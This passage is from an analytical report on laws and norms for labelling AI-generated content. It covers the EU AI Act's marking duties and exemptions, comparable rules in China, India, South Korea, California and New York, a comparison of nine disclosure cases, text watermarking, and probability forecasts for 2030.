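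Because of the grace period, a missing mark in the upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues published in September was not yet a breach if the tool was already on the market in July. On 2 December, Jarovsky (2026) told providers in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that they could now face fines for unmarked output. Repeating the test would give the first fair measure of whether providers of older tools comply.

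### Editing, art and satire

Providers don't have to mark output if their tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's examples include correcting grammar, translating text, reducing noise and removing red eye. Providers must mark rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, as well as all AI summaries. They must also mark a picture if removing a person from it changes its meaning.

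This test depends on how an edit affects the picture's meaning, which makes it closer to Garrett's defence of the pyramid cover than to the ban on alteration. Under the guidelines, removing a passer-by may be too minor to make a picture a deepfake, although the Associated Press dropped Contreras for a similarly small edit. The Commission is stricter about journalistic images, which may count as deepfakes if AI substantially edits the background in ways that go beyond normal editorial practice. A newspaper could therefore need a label for an edit that an advertiser could make without one.

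That makes sense, since people expect more accuracy from news photographs. But national authorities will have to decide case by case which edits are substantial, and contest juries have struggled for years with a similar judgment about when toning is "excessive".

The definition of a deepfake is broad in other respects. The Act covers realistic AI content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events, and the Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. An invented woman on an invented street can therefore be a deepfake, but an elephant driving a car can't. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. If children or older people are likely to see the content, the deployer must also consider whether it would fool them.

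Artistic, satirical and fictional works get a lighter disclosure duty instead of a full exemption. A film company that makes an actor look younger with AI must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. The lighter duty covers a satirical picture of a politician if the satire is evident, and AI music in a real artist's style. It doesn't cover a shopping-channel video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product. If a work is both creative and informative, the full duty applies.

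### One article, several answers

The exemption for text requires either that a person with relevant knowledge review the substance of what the AI wrote, or that an editor with the power to change or reject the text exercise real control over it. Either way, someone must check the facts. A person or company must also take legal responsibility for publication and make their identity and contact details easy to find.

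Suppose a chatbot writes an article about a town council's decision to close a library. The table applies the European Commission's guidelines to different uses of the article.

| What happens to the article | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| A newspaper editor checks the facts and approves it, and the publisher takes responsibility | No |
| A news website posts it automatically | Yes |
| A second AI system edits it and a person corrects only the grammar | Yes |
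| An editor approves it, then AI rewrites part of it | Yes |
| A resident posts it on an unpaid personal blog | Probably not, because the Act excludes personal use |
| The chatbot shows it only to the person who asked for it | No, because nobody has published it |

A reader who sees no label can't conclude that a person wrote the article. An editor may have checked an AI's draft, the law may not apply to the publisher, or the publisher may have broken the law.

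For text, EU legislators accept responsibility as a substitute for disclosure, much as Paul Gigot did when he defended Druckenmiller's column, but unlike him they also require a factual check. Cleveland.com's note about AI assistance would probably be optional in the EU, provided its editors do the checking they describe. Scholarly papers could be exempt too, since the Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review. Journals can still require disclosure under their own rules.

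The exemption's weakness is that outsiders can't see whether the review happened. Russell and colleagues found false claims in American newspapers, which is a reason not to assume that it did. An authority investigating a European newspaper would need its internal records or its editors' testimony.

Pictures, audio and video have no equivalent exemption. A newspaper must label an AI-made video of a politician even if an editor has reviewed and approved it. Newspapers have likewise long been stricter about pictures than about prose.

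### A voluntary code and two icons

The Act doesn't specify how to mark or label content, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in June 2026. Providers who sign the code agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If a platform strips the metadata, another mark may remain.

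Deployers who sign can use icons that distinguish fully AI-generated content from partially AI-modified content. The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples of partial modification: an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in, and a photograph of an empty apartment with furniture added. The same icon is accurate for both, although viewers have far more reason to care about the face swap.

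About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, roughly half of them small, recently founded companies. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the providers' section, but not the image generator Midjourney or the music generators Suno and Udio. Those three must still obey the Act, but have to show by other means that their marking is adequate. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even for signatories, following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

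The marking duty also covers text, which until now has rarely had marks that a platform or editor could read. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark text written by its Claude models. If other providers do the same, an editor who suspects that a column was machine-generated could check for a mark instead of relying only on a detector that analyses style. A contributor could still evade this check by rewriting the text or using a tool that adds no mark.

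### Who can fine whom

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, and €6,000 for a small website that publishes unlabelled AI news and has an annual turnover of €200,000.

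Large providers also have a more powerful supervisor. The Commission's AI Office oversees AI tools whose provider also made the underlying model, and tools built into the largest platforms and search engines. This should include the best-known chatbots and image generators. The European Union's July regulation lets the Office inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The Office must also publish its decisions and name the companies, so a fine also damages a company's reputation.

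National authorities supervise most deployers, and many countries were slow to designate them. The deadline was August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 EU countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). More may have been added since, but a country that missed the deadline by seven months had little time to train inspectors before August 2026.

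Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. Complaints may help with deepfakes of recognisable people, who have a reason to object. They will probably help less with routine AI text, which readers seldom recognise and which harms no specific person. Norway's press council had the same problem with manipulated photographs.

EU regulators show signs of preparing for enforcement. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities on the agenda for its September meeting. He thinks the agenda reads like that of a regulator with cases already under way. That is a lot to infer from an agenda, and he doesn't cite any fine for a missing label.

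### China, India, South Korea and California

Four other governments divide these duties differently. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act in January 2026 and India's amended rules for internet companies in February 2026. California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, then delayed its start and widened its scope with a second law, AB 853.

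| Place | Who must act | Required label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | A label people can see or hear, and a mark in the file's metadata | No separate fine; authorities apply existing laws |
| India | Services that offer AI tools, and social platforms | A prominent label, and permanent metadata where feasible | A platform can lose legal protection for what its users post |
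| South Korea | Companies that offer AI products and services | Notice that a product uses AI, and labels on its output | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California | AI providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | A hidden mark in images, video and audio, with the option of a visible one | $5,000 per violation, for each day it continues |

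China's measures cover more people than Article 50 does, because ordinary users must declare the AI content they post. Platforms must also check files for marks and tell viewers how sure they are that a post is AI-generated. They label a post as AI-generated if they find a mark in its metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader's declaration supports this, and as suspected AI-generated if they have only detected traces of AI. These grades would suit AI detectors well, since a detector's flag is never proof.

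India also makes large platforms ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer. A platform that fails to do so could lose its legal protection and become liable for its users' posts, which could cost it much more than a fine. That risk may lead platforms to label too much, as Meta did when it put "Made with AI" on real photographs.

South Korea has taken the most lenient approach. Its law applies to AI companies but not to people who only use their products, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The lack of fines in 2026 therefore can't be used to judge how many companies comply.

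California's law addresses the loss of provenance records most directly. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, camera makers must give buyers the option to record such data. The EU requires providers to add marks but only encourages platforms to keep them, so a mark that meets every European requirement could still be lost on upload.

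### Synthetic performers in New York

New York's much narrower law has, since 9 June 2026, required advertisements in the state to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer, defined as digitally created media that appear as a real person. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reports a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only for translation, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that themselves feature synthetic performers.

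The law's biggest supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the state governor said it respects the creative workforce as well as protecting consumers. The label can help protect actors' work even if viewers learn little from it, because an advertiser who expects the label to be embarrassing may hire an actor instead. Norway's government similarly hopes its label will discourage retouching.

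The penalties alone are too small to have that effect on a large campaign. If an advertiser expected the label to cost it $20,000 in sales, it would be better off not disclosing the synthetic performer, even if it were certain to be caught and to pay a $5,000 penalty. France's maximum fine for unlabelled retouching can rise with the cost of the advertisement, but New York's amounts are fixed. A well-known brand may still comply because its lawyers insist or because it fears bad publicity.

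Advertising groups opposed the law. The American Association of Advertising Agencies said it would create uncertainty and discourage innovation. In January 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for digital advertising, published its own disclosure framework, which calls for a label only if AI affects authenticity, identity or representation in a way that could mislead consumers.

The two rules differ most over harmless uses. If an advertisement shows an AI-generated woman wearing an accurately photographed coat, New York requires a label because she looks like a real person. Under the industry's framework, the advertiser would first ask whether using a synthetic woman could mislead a buyer, and might decide that it couldn't because the coat is real.

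The framework would produce fewer but more informative labels. Its weakness is that the advertiser decides whether a label is needed and benefits from deciding that it isn't. New York's rule leaves less room for this, because an advertiser usually knows whether it hired an actor. The ban on altering news photographs has the same practical advantage.

### Can a law sustain a norm that custom doesn't?

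The main theoretical argument for labelling laws is that a fine doesn't shrink when other people stop disclosing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, exposure cost a maker 200 times the share of makers who disclosed, and disclosure paid only while that share was above half. Now add a legal fine of 100. With the chance of exposure still at 10%, the expected cost of hiding AI use becomes

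0.1 × (200 × share + 100) = 20 × share + 10.

This is above the label penalty of 10 as long as anyone discloses, so the norm no longer collapses when fewer than half do.

But the fine works only if authorities find enough breaches. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected cost is 4 × share + 2, which never exceeds 6, so makers are better off hiding their AI use even if everyone else discloses. Influencer advertising in the United States fits this pattern, and disclosure was far from complete even in Germany, where the courts were more active.

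On this reasoning, Article 50 should work much better on providers than on deployers. Anyone can generate a picture with a well-known tool and check whether it has a mark, so a large provider that ignores the law is very likely to be caught. There are far more deployers, and an authority must establish that AI made the content before acting against one. Providers' marks will make that easier, but they won't help against someone who removes the mark or runs a freely available model with the marking turned off.

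Critics argue that broad labelling duties produce labels nobody reads. Participants in the experiment by Adena and colleagues recalled picture sources poorly, which gives this some support, but the stronger claim that labels lose their effect with repetition is still a guess.

The objection applies more to visible labels than to hidden marks, which can cover nearly everything without tiring anyone. The EU largely follows this division, requiring machine-readable marks broadly and visible disclosure more narrowly. Its wide definition of a deepfake weakens the division, because companies may have to label many realistic but harmless pictures. They also have reason to label when unsure, since the AI Act punishes a missing label but not an unnecessary one. Fewer visible labels with more specific wording would be more useful. Someone looking at an apartment advertisement, for example, mainly needs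 to know that the furniture isn't in the apartment.

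## What the cases share, and forecasts for AI labels

Labelling laws add a penalty, but disclosure norms also depend on other conditions. Five are worth checking in every case:

- People can tell where the boundary lies between what the rule covers and what it doesn't.
- Someone has a fair chance of detecting a breach.
- An enforcer controls the offender's career or access to an audience.
- Complying costs the maker little.
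- The audience treats the content as evidence.

### Nine cases compared

The table lists the norms roughly from most to least hardened. The last five columns are judgments, not measurements. The table omits Deezer because the company tags AI music itself rather than asking musicians to disclose it, and omits the labelling laws because nobody has yet measured compliance with them.

| Case | Rule | Compliance | Penalty | Coverage | Clear boundary | Detection | Strong enforcer | Low cost | Seen as evidence |
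|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News photographs: adding or removing objects | Ban | 87–96% of contest entries checked | Dismissal | All news pictures | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Games on Steam | Disclosure required | At least about half | Delayed release | AI content that players encounter | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Social platforms | Label required on many | 33% of test posts in 2025, about 60% in a smaller 2026 test | Lost reach | Mostly realistic content | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
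| Magazine covers | House rules | No figures | Bad publicity | Constructed pictures | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| News photographs: toning | "Minor" changes only | 79–97% of contest entries checked | Usually a lost prize | All news pictures | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Scholarly papers | Disclosure required by most journals | About 3% of likely AI users | Retraction, rarely | More than basic grammar help | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
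| Influencer advertising in the US | Disclosure required | 4–18% | Almost none | All paid posts | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Newspaper text | Usually none | 3.5% of flagged articles | An occasional editor's note | Varies by paper | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1990s labels for altered photographs | Mostly voluntary | Rare | Almost none | Altered press pictures | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |

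The norm has clearly become stronger only in the top three cases, which are also the only ones without a "no" for boundary, detection or enforcer. One favourable condition does little by itself. Influencers had a clear boundary, since a post is either paid or it isn't, but almost no reason to fear a fine. Journal editors can retract a paper, but they can seldom tell whether its author broke the rule.

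Whether an audience treats content as evidence is a poor predictor of whether its maker follows a disclosure rule. Game developers are far more likely to disclose AI use than scientists are, though few people regard games as evidence. This condition may better explain why people want a rule than whether makers follow it.

The pattern is only suggestive, because nine cases can't separate the effects of five conditions, and the outcomes were already known when the cases were scored. Two cases also fit the pattern poorly. In the magazine-cover case, *Newsweek* tightened its credit rule although nobody outside the magazine could punish it, and the photographers' ban hardened while newsrooms were detecting few edits.

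That case makes more sense if we separate the chance that someone suspects a change from the chance that they can then prove it. Picture editors seldom suspected anything, but once a reader or colleague did, they could often compare the picture with its original file or with another photographer's frame. AI text is easy to suspect, because anyone can run a column through a detector, but proof is scarce. An editor can punish a breach severely without seeming unfair if they can prove it, but has good reason to hesitate if they only suspect it.

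### A ban succeeded where labels failed

News photography is the best example of a hardened norm, but that norm is a ban on altering pictures. The labels that journalists proposed for altered news pictures in the 1990s failed. This weakens the argument that AI labels will succeed because the ban did.

The history suggests that the editors who care most about AI content will forbid it rather than label it. World Press Photo and several large opinion pages have already done so, and a count of AI labels would not include their bans.

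A ban also discourages honesty in borderline cases. Under a label rule, a guest columnist can admit to shortening a draft with a chatbot and still be published, but at the *New York Times* the same columnist would be admitting to breaking the rules. The ban on altering photographs had this problem too, since Contreras lost his contract after reporting his own edit, but few photographers needed to clone anything to do their jobs. Many writers now find AI useful every day, so a ban on it gives them much more to hide than photographers had.

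### Limits of the comparison with photography

Picture desks were few, and their staff shared a profession. A photographer dismissed by one agency had to look for work among editors who knew why. Instagram has 3 billion users, according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, and most of them share no training or employer. Even photography's institutions have not agreed on how to handle AI. Ritchin, who proposed the 1994 icon, told Blind about their "continuing reluctance" to take the changes seriously and "decide on a common response".

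The enforcers' interests also differ. A news agency sells accurate pictures and gains little from software that alters them. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop", reports that large social platforms pay some creators of low-quality AI content while building their own AI tools. It quotes a Meta vice president who expected AI accounts to "actually exist on our platforms" much as human accounts do.

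Unlike a photograph, text has no raw file, but providers are now building a partial substitute. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates for the next one. Normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

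A simplified example with invented numbers shows why length matters. Suppose every such choice is between two equally good words. A human writer would match the key half the time by luck, so the chance of matching every choice is 1 in 1,024 for 10 choices and about 1 in a million for 20. If someone rewrites half of a watermarked text that contains 20 choices, about 15 would still match. A human text would do at least that well about 2% of the time, so the result would be suspicious but not conclusive. In a longer text with 200 choices, 150 matches would be almost impossible by luck.

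The real method is more complex but has the same weakness with short texts. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

Even a clear watermark match proves less than a raw file does. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and a light proofread may leave no detectable trace. The watermark would therefore help the *New York Times*, whose rule forbids even AI editing, much more than the *Wall Street Journal*, which asks whether the argument is the author's own. Each provider also has its own key, so an editor would need to run the text through several detectors.

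Within two weeks of Anthropic's explanation, a developer released a tool that he said could remove the mark. Edwards (2026) reports in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the developer was concerned about honest users. Some fiction writers feared that a watermark would ruin their reputations even if they had used Claude for only part of the work. This is another case of the label penalty, though readers can't see the mark.

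AI labels have two advantages over the 1990s labels. The tool can add the mark without a publisher's cooperation, and some governments now require it to. But the United States has no federal watermarking requirement, and California's law leaves out text, according to CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp*.

### Labels stabilise through law and shared standards

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues for legal duties to disclose AI-made content in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power*. A company knows whether AI made its content, but its customers have little means of finding out. Contract law in many places deals with similar gaps in knowledge by requiring the party who can easily identify a hidden defect to disclose it.

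Viljoen doubts that voluntary labels can do the same job, because many customers want human work, imitating it is cheap, and few people will catch a company that passes off AI content as human. Even a well-meaning company may take the credit for announcing a labelling scheme and then spend too little on enforcing it, which she calls "humanwashing". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, was blunter about the platforms' patchy results in March 2026, telling Indicator that their voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

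Later developments give this forecast some support. The EU's marking duty has taken effect, and wide use of its code should reduce the format mismatches behind many missing labels. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Poland's AI enforcement office began work on 28 October, can inspect and fine companies, and is the first such national body in the EU. The report adds that officials are still drafting the common technical standards, so companies face fines before they know exactly how to mark some content.

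Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow, makes the best objection. She expects ordinary people to accept automatic labels, while "the unscrupulous will evade them" and others will find services that don't add any. She cites "the hopeless history of mandatory spam labelling" as a precedent. Honest marketers could follow such a rule, but the senders who caused most of the trouble had no reason to.

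This objection counts strongly against the hope that labels will stop deception, but less against the forecast that they will become common. Edwards herself thinks watermarks will probably keep working in general consumer and commercial use, because most people won't bother with removal tools. The norm could therefore become stable for routine content and still miss a large share of deliberate fakes.

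Labels might also remain stable but become useless. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, compares them with cookie banners, which many people have learned to accept without reading. He wants regulators to measure whether people understand a label, and whether they wrongly take unlabelled content to be genuine. Both are worth measuring, though the comparison is imperfect. People learn to dismiss cookie banners because the banners interrupt them until they click something, but an AI label requires no response, so people may overlook it from the start.

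American law could limit how far mandatory labels spread. A federal appeals court struck down a Maryland law that made newspapers disclose information about political advertising. Viljoen thinks a general AI rule would be legally safer because it would apply whatever the content said. But she expects political and entertainment content to have stronger protection when no commercial contract is involved. Legislators will probably find advertising easier to regulate than opinion.

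### Labels fade as AI use becomes ordinary

Two days after Druckenmiller's column appeared, Semafor wrote that the stigma against using AI for writing "appears to be wearing off". Druckenmiller had told NOTUS, "I write everything using AI now", and said he wasn't embarrassed by it. If most writers start working this way, readers will learn almost nothing from a label that reads only "AI-assisted".

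A more informative label would require details that editors may not want to collect. Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, asked whether papers would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot, according to To Vima. He also suspects that many writers already use AI as a sounding board, a use few disclosure rules would cover. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games makes a similar argument about games.

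The coverage of AI labels has already started to shrink. Meta moved the label for AI-edited pictures into a menu, Valve excluded coding assistants, and the EU exempts standard editing. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they let people use a good deal of AI without having to disclose it.

The main evidence against this forecast is that audiences still punish people who admit AI use. Semafor reports in the same item that LinkedIn users have clicked a button marked "Seems like AI slop" more than a million times. In Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it's 'really irresponsible' of Steam*, Sweeney himself complains that a Steam disclosure attracts "a hater community trying to kill the game". The gap between games with and without AI disclosures hasn't narrowed, though lower quality may explain part of it.

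As Dhawan argues, the stigma of using AI to write has so far worn off mainly for people with Druckenmiller's standing. Even Semafor said the *Journal* should tell readers when AI had done substantial work on an article.

If people are still penalized for admitting AI use and can still hide it safely, labels will be scarce because people are concealing what they do. A count of labels would not distinguish this concealment from tacit acceptance, which can last because exposure changes nothing. Concealment is more fragile, since a new detector or a shared watermark check could expose thousands of people at once. That exposure might lead to stricter enforcement, or it might reveal that everyone was hiding AI use, a discovery that Bicchieri's account suggests could end the norm.

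### Labels hold in curated spaces and fail in open ones

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Sloppy AI Entry*, points out that people have long left filtering to others "who built a reputation and a business on that basis". He expects AI content to become good enough to defeat technological filters, which would leave the filtering to trusted institutions. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The AI Slop Online Is Drowning Democracy* describes the other half of the split as "a second-tier internet" for people who don't pay for content. Miklian and Hoelscher (2026), in *A New Digital Divide?*, call this part of the internet the "slop economy".

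Sweeney conceded part of this argument in 2025. He called AI tags "relevant to art exhibits for authorship disclosure" and to marketplaces where buyers need to know who holds the rights, according to TechRadar's *Epic’s Tim Sweeney says AI tags make ‘no sense’*. In both places, someone selecting or licensing a particular work has a reason to ask how it was made.

The forecast depends on audiences rewarding careful outlets. Most news leaders in a Reuters Institute survey expected misinformation and AI content to strengthen support for news media, but Nic Newman, the longtime author of the institute's reports, said this "may be wishful thinking". He told PinkNews (*AI fatigue may strengthen trust in news media*, 2026) that many people deeply distrust the news media and some are happy to check facts with user comments or chatbots. Gans adds that AI can imitate a trusted source.

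A curated outlet may also hide its own use of AI. In 2026 the American newspaper chain McClatchy introduced a tool that turns its reporters' work into new articles. Viljoen reports that the chain's chief of staff told a meeting that if journalists had no contractual right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". Another executive said human bylines would show "authority" to Google and so raise the articles in search results. Journalists at several of the papers responded by withholding their bylines. An editor's power over contributors did not protect readers here, because the publisher itself wanted to hide the AI's role.

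The compliance figures are even harder to square with a simple split between curated and open spaces. Only about 3% of the likely AI content in newspapers and journals, which are curated, has a disclosure, while open social platforms labelled a third of test posts in 2025 and more in 2026. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the test posts often had machine-readable marks and were not disguised. But they suggest that curation matters less than whether an enforcer can check the content. In both kinds of space, compliance is fairly good for pictures with an original file or an intact mark and poor for prose.

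A split is still likely, but probably as much between types of content as between types of outlet. Curated spaces will often ban AI instead of labeling it.

### Marks move to genuine content

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic, and has written that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". Under his proposal, camera makers would sign pictures at capture, so proof that a picture is real would come from people who gain by providing it.

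Engadget objected that Mosseri was making authenticity "someone else's problem, not Meta's", but Instagram would still have to preserve and display the signatures. Mosseri also suggested that creators could prove they were real with raw, unflattering pictures. That can't work for long, because an image generator can produce an unflattering picture as easily as a polished one.

HotHardware's *Instagram Issues Warning Over AI Content And Calls Out Camera Makers* raises a harder problem with the example of a photographer who uses AI to remove a stray power line. A signing system can record that edit, but somebody must still decide whether the result counts as a real photograph. News agencies already ban such edits, but most other people who take photographs have never agreed on a rule.

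Ritchin would instead rely on the photographer's authorship, which he co-founded a group called Writing with Light to emphasise. "We trust the photographer, not the camera," he told Blind. The two proposals work well together for professionals with a reputation to protect, who can be held responsible for staging that a signature wouldn't reveal, but they do less for an anonymous witness.

Edwards worries that people and automated systems will start to treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or untrue. She cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing that found no major platform was filtering content by watermark yet. Marking genuine pictures seems likely to spread gradually where professionals sell them, but it is of little use for text, because no device can certify that a person thought of a sentence.

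### Forecasts to 2030

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgment. They are rough estimates of where each norm will stand at the end of 2030.

| Content | Outcome by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic news images | The largest news agencies still forbid AI-generated additions to news photographs | 90% |
| Realistic news images | Most of those agencies' new photographs reach readers with a provenance record they can open | 30% |
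| Bylined text | Fewer than a quarter of American newspaper articles that a detector flags as AI-written disclose it | 80% |
| Advertising | Most advertisements showing realistic AI-generated people on Meta's and Google's services in the EU have a disclosure | 70% |
| Social video | The largest video platforms label most undisguised videos from leading AI tools | 80% |
| Social video | The same platforms label most realistic deepfakes in ordinary posts | 20% |

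For news images, the ban meets nearly all five conditions, and generative fill violates it as clearly as cloning did. Agencies also sell to customers who need to trust their pictures. If the ban weakens, it will probably weaken through permitted tools such as noise reduction. Provenance records are much less likely to succeed because every step from the camera to the newspaper's website must preserve them.

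Bylined text has no clear boundary, and newspapers that care about it tend to prefer bans. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* explains that in Europe, genuine, documented human review removes the duty to label AI text, so a careful newspaper can comply without telling readers anything. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that watermark checks become routine in newsrooms or that journalists' unions win disclosure in their contracts. The dispute at McClatchy suggests that unions might try to.

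Disclosure in advertising has better prospects than the influencer record suggests. An influencer can post an undisclosed advertisement without anyone's approval, but a company that buys space from Meta or Google must submit the advertisement first. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that Meta made AI disclosure mandatory and automatic on its advertisements from 1 June 2026, and that undisclosed AI content has become a leading reason for rejecting them. In July, Google added a panel explaining how an advertisement was made. The forecast includes disclosures that viewers must click to read. If it required a notice on the advertisement itself, 45% would be a better estimate, because advertisers have a strong incentive to hide the notice.

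Labelling on social video depends mainly on software. TikTok's systems have labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud. YouTube now labels AI videos automatically and promises that the label won't reduce a video's recommendations or its access to advertising income, as The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) reports. That makes complying easier, and the EU's marking duty should give platforms more signals to detect. Neither change does much to stop people who want to deceive viewers, because they can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one. Platforms labelled only about a third of the deepfakes in the 2026 sample, and unmarked fakes will become harder to recognise as video generators improve.
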